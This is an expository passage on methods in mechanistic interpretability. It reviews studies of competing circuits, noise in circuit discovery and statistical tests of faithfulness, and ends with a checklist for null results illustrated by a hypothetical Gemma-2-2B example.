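Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, mainly on indirect object identification. Their method gives every edge a switch and trains the switches until a small set of edges can do the task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, yet both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

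Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, but I think their results support a weaker claim. The 11 shared edges were over 90% accurate on their own, so the circuits seem to have a common core. Removing the first circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have kept working, unless the other remaining edges interfered.

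The core shrinks further, to three edges, which together give the right answer on 86.7% of prompts. They run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The three-edge circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head probably attends about equally to every token. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, because "John" occurs twice. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit succeeds through a shortcut that reveals little about the full model, where head 10.7 mostly lowers the score of the right answer.

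No single edge in the core is necessary, since removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%. Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without any of the three edges, separately on receiver-first and giver-first prompts, and still found small ones that worked well.

Other search methods also return different circuits, even without a penalty for overlap. ACDC, which patches edges in turn and removes the unimportant ones, must visit a layer's heads in some order. Chen and colleagues changed only that order, which should not matter because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The resulting circuits averaged about 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

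Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and the sequences used either common or rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most frequency groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave a similar result.

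### How much of the difference is noise

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the estimation added noise.

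Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits found with EAP-IG change when the prompts change, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each task, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit on each. Across indirect object identification, agreement and greater-than, the circuits overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits from newly generated datasets reached 0.79, which is odd because one would expect new prompts to make circuits differ more.

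Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit for indirect object identification had an index of only 0.07 with the typical circuit. However, the circuits in this comparison had between 3 and 12 parts and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that reproduce the model this poorly can differ for many reasons. The greater-than results are more worrying, because most of those circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts, yet the lowest index was still as low as 0.09.

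More prompts or better estimates can reduce noise, but they give no basis for choosing between two circuits that perform equally well. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured is consistent with several valid circuits but doesn't prove that they exist. A study of capitals should therefore repeat its search on resampled prompts before interpreting any single edge. If the edges change but the circuits still work on one another's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying, the shared edges are the best place to look for the mechanism.

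### Testing a circuit against chance

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied formal statistical tests to six known circuits. Two came from tiny hand-programmed models, so the true circuit was known. Two came from small experimental transformers, one for repeating an earlier sequence (induction) and one for completing Python documentation. The other two were the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small.

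| Circuit | Performs like the full model | Rest of the model loses the task | Has no spare edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-programmed circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect object identification | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

To pass the test in the first column, a circuit must outscore the full model on about half the prompts. A circuit that scored 3.9 wherever the model scored 4.0 would fail, so a circuit can fail this test and still be highly faithful. For the last column, Shi and colleagues added random paths to each circuit and measured the effect of removing an added edge. They counted an original edge as spare if removing it had no greater effect. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss.

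Both GPT-2 Small circuits were nevertheless more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. This is limited evidence, because even random circuits that large are likely to lack a necessary edge if the task needs many. Suppose a task needs 20 particular edges. If each has a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, all 20 will be there only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. A circuit with all 20 will usually be more faithful than a random one, however many other edges it contains. The comparison makes luck an unlikely explanation for the two circuits' faithfulness, but a different circuit with the same essential edges would also pass.

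Removing a circuit to see what breaks has difficulties besides backup heads. Shi and colleagues removed edges by replacing their values with those from a corrupted prompt, and found that removing either GPT-2 Small circuit changed the model's performance more than removing every edge in the model. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is, on its own, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

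### Scores that depend on the test

The indirect-object circuit's published score of 87% depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's specified edges at the specified tokens, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Other reasonable combinations of testing methods gave scores below zero. Scores were also higher on giver-first prompts than on receiver-first ones.

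Faithfulness scores vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can look faithful on average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

A circuit test is easier when it keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only the selected ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

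Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny hand-programmed model that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries the position of each token. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so the edge belongs to the circuit if researchers ablate edges by setting their values to zero, but not if they substitute values from the corrupted prompt. When they compared the search results with the correct circuit for the ablation used, all three search methods they tried had recovered it perfectly. Automatic searches can therefore find the right circuit, at least in very simple models, if researchers specify what the circuit is supposed to explain.

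### Two searches that fell short

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the circuit or the method may have missed it. Two informal studies that used sparse-autoencoder features failed in different ways.

In the first, researchers repeated the feature-circuit method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, hoping to explain ordinary predictions step by step. They tried five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". For each, they found the feature with the largest estimated influence on the prediction, then traced the connections that led to it. Only two of the five top features clearly promoted the token that the model favoured, a closing bracket in one case and "question" in the other. The connections didn't help explain even these two, because most of the earlier features had no clear meaning, and the most interpretable one, which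 responded to casual exclamations, fed into both top features.

The researchers concluded that autoencoders trained separately on each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and that this probably requires features spanning several layers. Five prompts are too few to establish this. The method also used no corrupted prompts, so features that are active in most kinds of text could score highly. That might explain why the same feature appeared for both a bracket and a quotation. Goodfire used features that span layers to study the greater-than task in the same model, and still didn't find a clean circuit. The failure on these five prompts is evidence against the method used, but only weak evidence that GPT-2 Small has no readable mechanism for them.

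In the second study, researchers asked a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters for the first letter of words beginning with "E", after a few worked examples. They estimated how much each feature in layer 5 raised the score of "E" compared with other letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had roughly ten times the influence of any other, so a small circuit for the task would probably contain just those two. But on about 20% of prompts, including one with the token "Env", the most influential feature was neither of these, so the circuit would leave it out.

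The missing features were not near-copies of the main two. The missing feature pointed even slightly in the same direction as either of them (a cosine similarity above 0.025) in only 6% of these cases, compared with almost a quarter of all features. The researchers suggest that backup features might take over when the main two are inactive. They studied only one layer and one letter, and they relied on estimated effects without testing the two-feature circuit directly. Their result still shows how averaging can produce a simple circuit that is wrong about many individual prompts.

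### A check for null results

Researchers can work through five questions before concluding that a model has no circuit for a relation. The order matters because a problem found at an early question makes the later answers hard to interpret.

1. Does the model do the task? If it usually gets the answer wrong, there may be no computation to find.
2. Is the answer a single token? If not, a search that scores only the next token covers only the beginning of the answer.
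3. Does the corrupted prompt isolate the relation? Parts with the same value in both prompts score zero, however important they are.
4. Does a known circuit turn up with the same settings? If not, the search itself is the likely problem.
5. Do a larger budget, a finer unit or grouped prompts change the result? The circuit may need more edges than the cut-off allows, lie inside the MLP blocks or differ between kinds of prompt.

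Results from Rai and colleagues show why the fourth question is necessary. With 5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, plain edge attribution patching found indirect-object circuits with faithfulness scores of -0.12 on receiver-first prompts and 0.12 on giver-first prompts. EAP-IG found circuits of the same size that scored 0.59 and 0.85. Someone who used only the first method might have reported that GPT-2 Small has no circuit for indirect-object identification, the best-studied task in the field.

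The known circuit should also resemble the one that researchers failed to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found no sign that rare and common tokens use different mechanisms, ran a good check of this kind. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and checked that their methods detected the difference. They also calculated how small an effect they could have missed, which makes a "no difference" result much more informative. Depending on the model, their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy.

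### Capitals found, sums not found

Suppose researchers use EAP-IG on Gemma-2-2B and keep 1% of the edges. Their circuit for capitals has a faithfulness of 0.88, but the one for two-digit sums has a faithfulness of only 0.20. They conclude that the model has a circuit for capitals and none for addition.

Gemma-2-2B answers 95% of both kinds of prompt correctly, so the first question raises no problem. The second question is a problem because the model splits numbers into digits and the search scored only the first digit of each answer. The researchers can search separately for the last digit by using "36 + 59 = 9" as the clean prompt, which the model should continue with "5".

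The corrupted prompts also make the comparison between capitals and sums less fair. For capitals, they replaced the country, so the search found parts that carry information about the country. For sums, they replaced the plus sign with a minus sign, so the search missed any part that carries information only about a number. A fairer comparison would replace one item in each prompt, such as by changing "36 + 59 = 9" to "36 + 58 = 9", where the next digit is 4. Suppose this change raised the score for sums to 0.45.

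Next, the researchers run the same search on subject-verb agreement and get a good circuit. This suggests that their code works, but agreement may need far fewer edges than addition. For a better comparison, they should try to reproduce one of the arithmetic circuits that Kisako and colleagues report in the same model. If they succeed, and their own circuit for the last digit then reaches 0.86 when they keep 5% of the edges, their result is a difference in circuit size rather than a missing circuit.

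If the score had stayed low, they would still have needed to try neurons, because Li and Subramani found that whole components can be too coarse to separate one task from another. They could also have run separate searches on sums with and without a carry.

At most, the results show that, for these prompts and this search, 1% of Gemma-2-2B's edges can carry most of the effect of changing the country, whereas the last digit of a sum took about 5%. A better search might find a smaller circuit for sums. The result for capitals doesn't show that the model has only one such circuit, and it provides no evidence about the parts that represent "capital of", because the relation was the same in every prompt. Even if the score for sums had stayed at 0.45 through every check, that would have shown only that this search found no compact circuit among the units and sizes tried.
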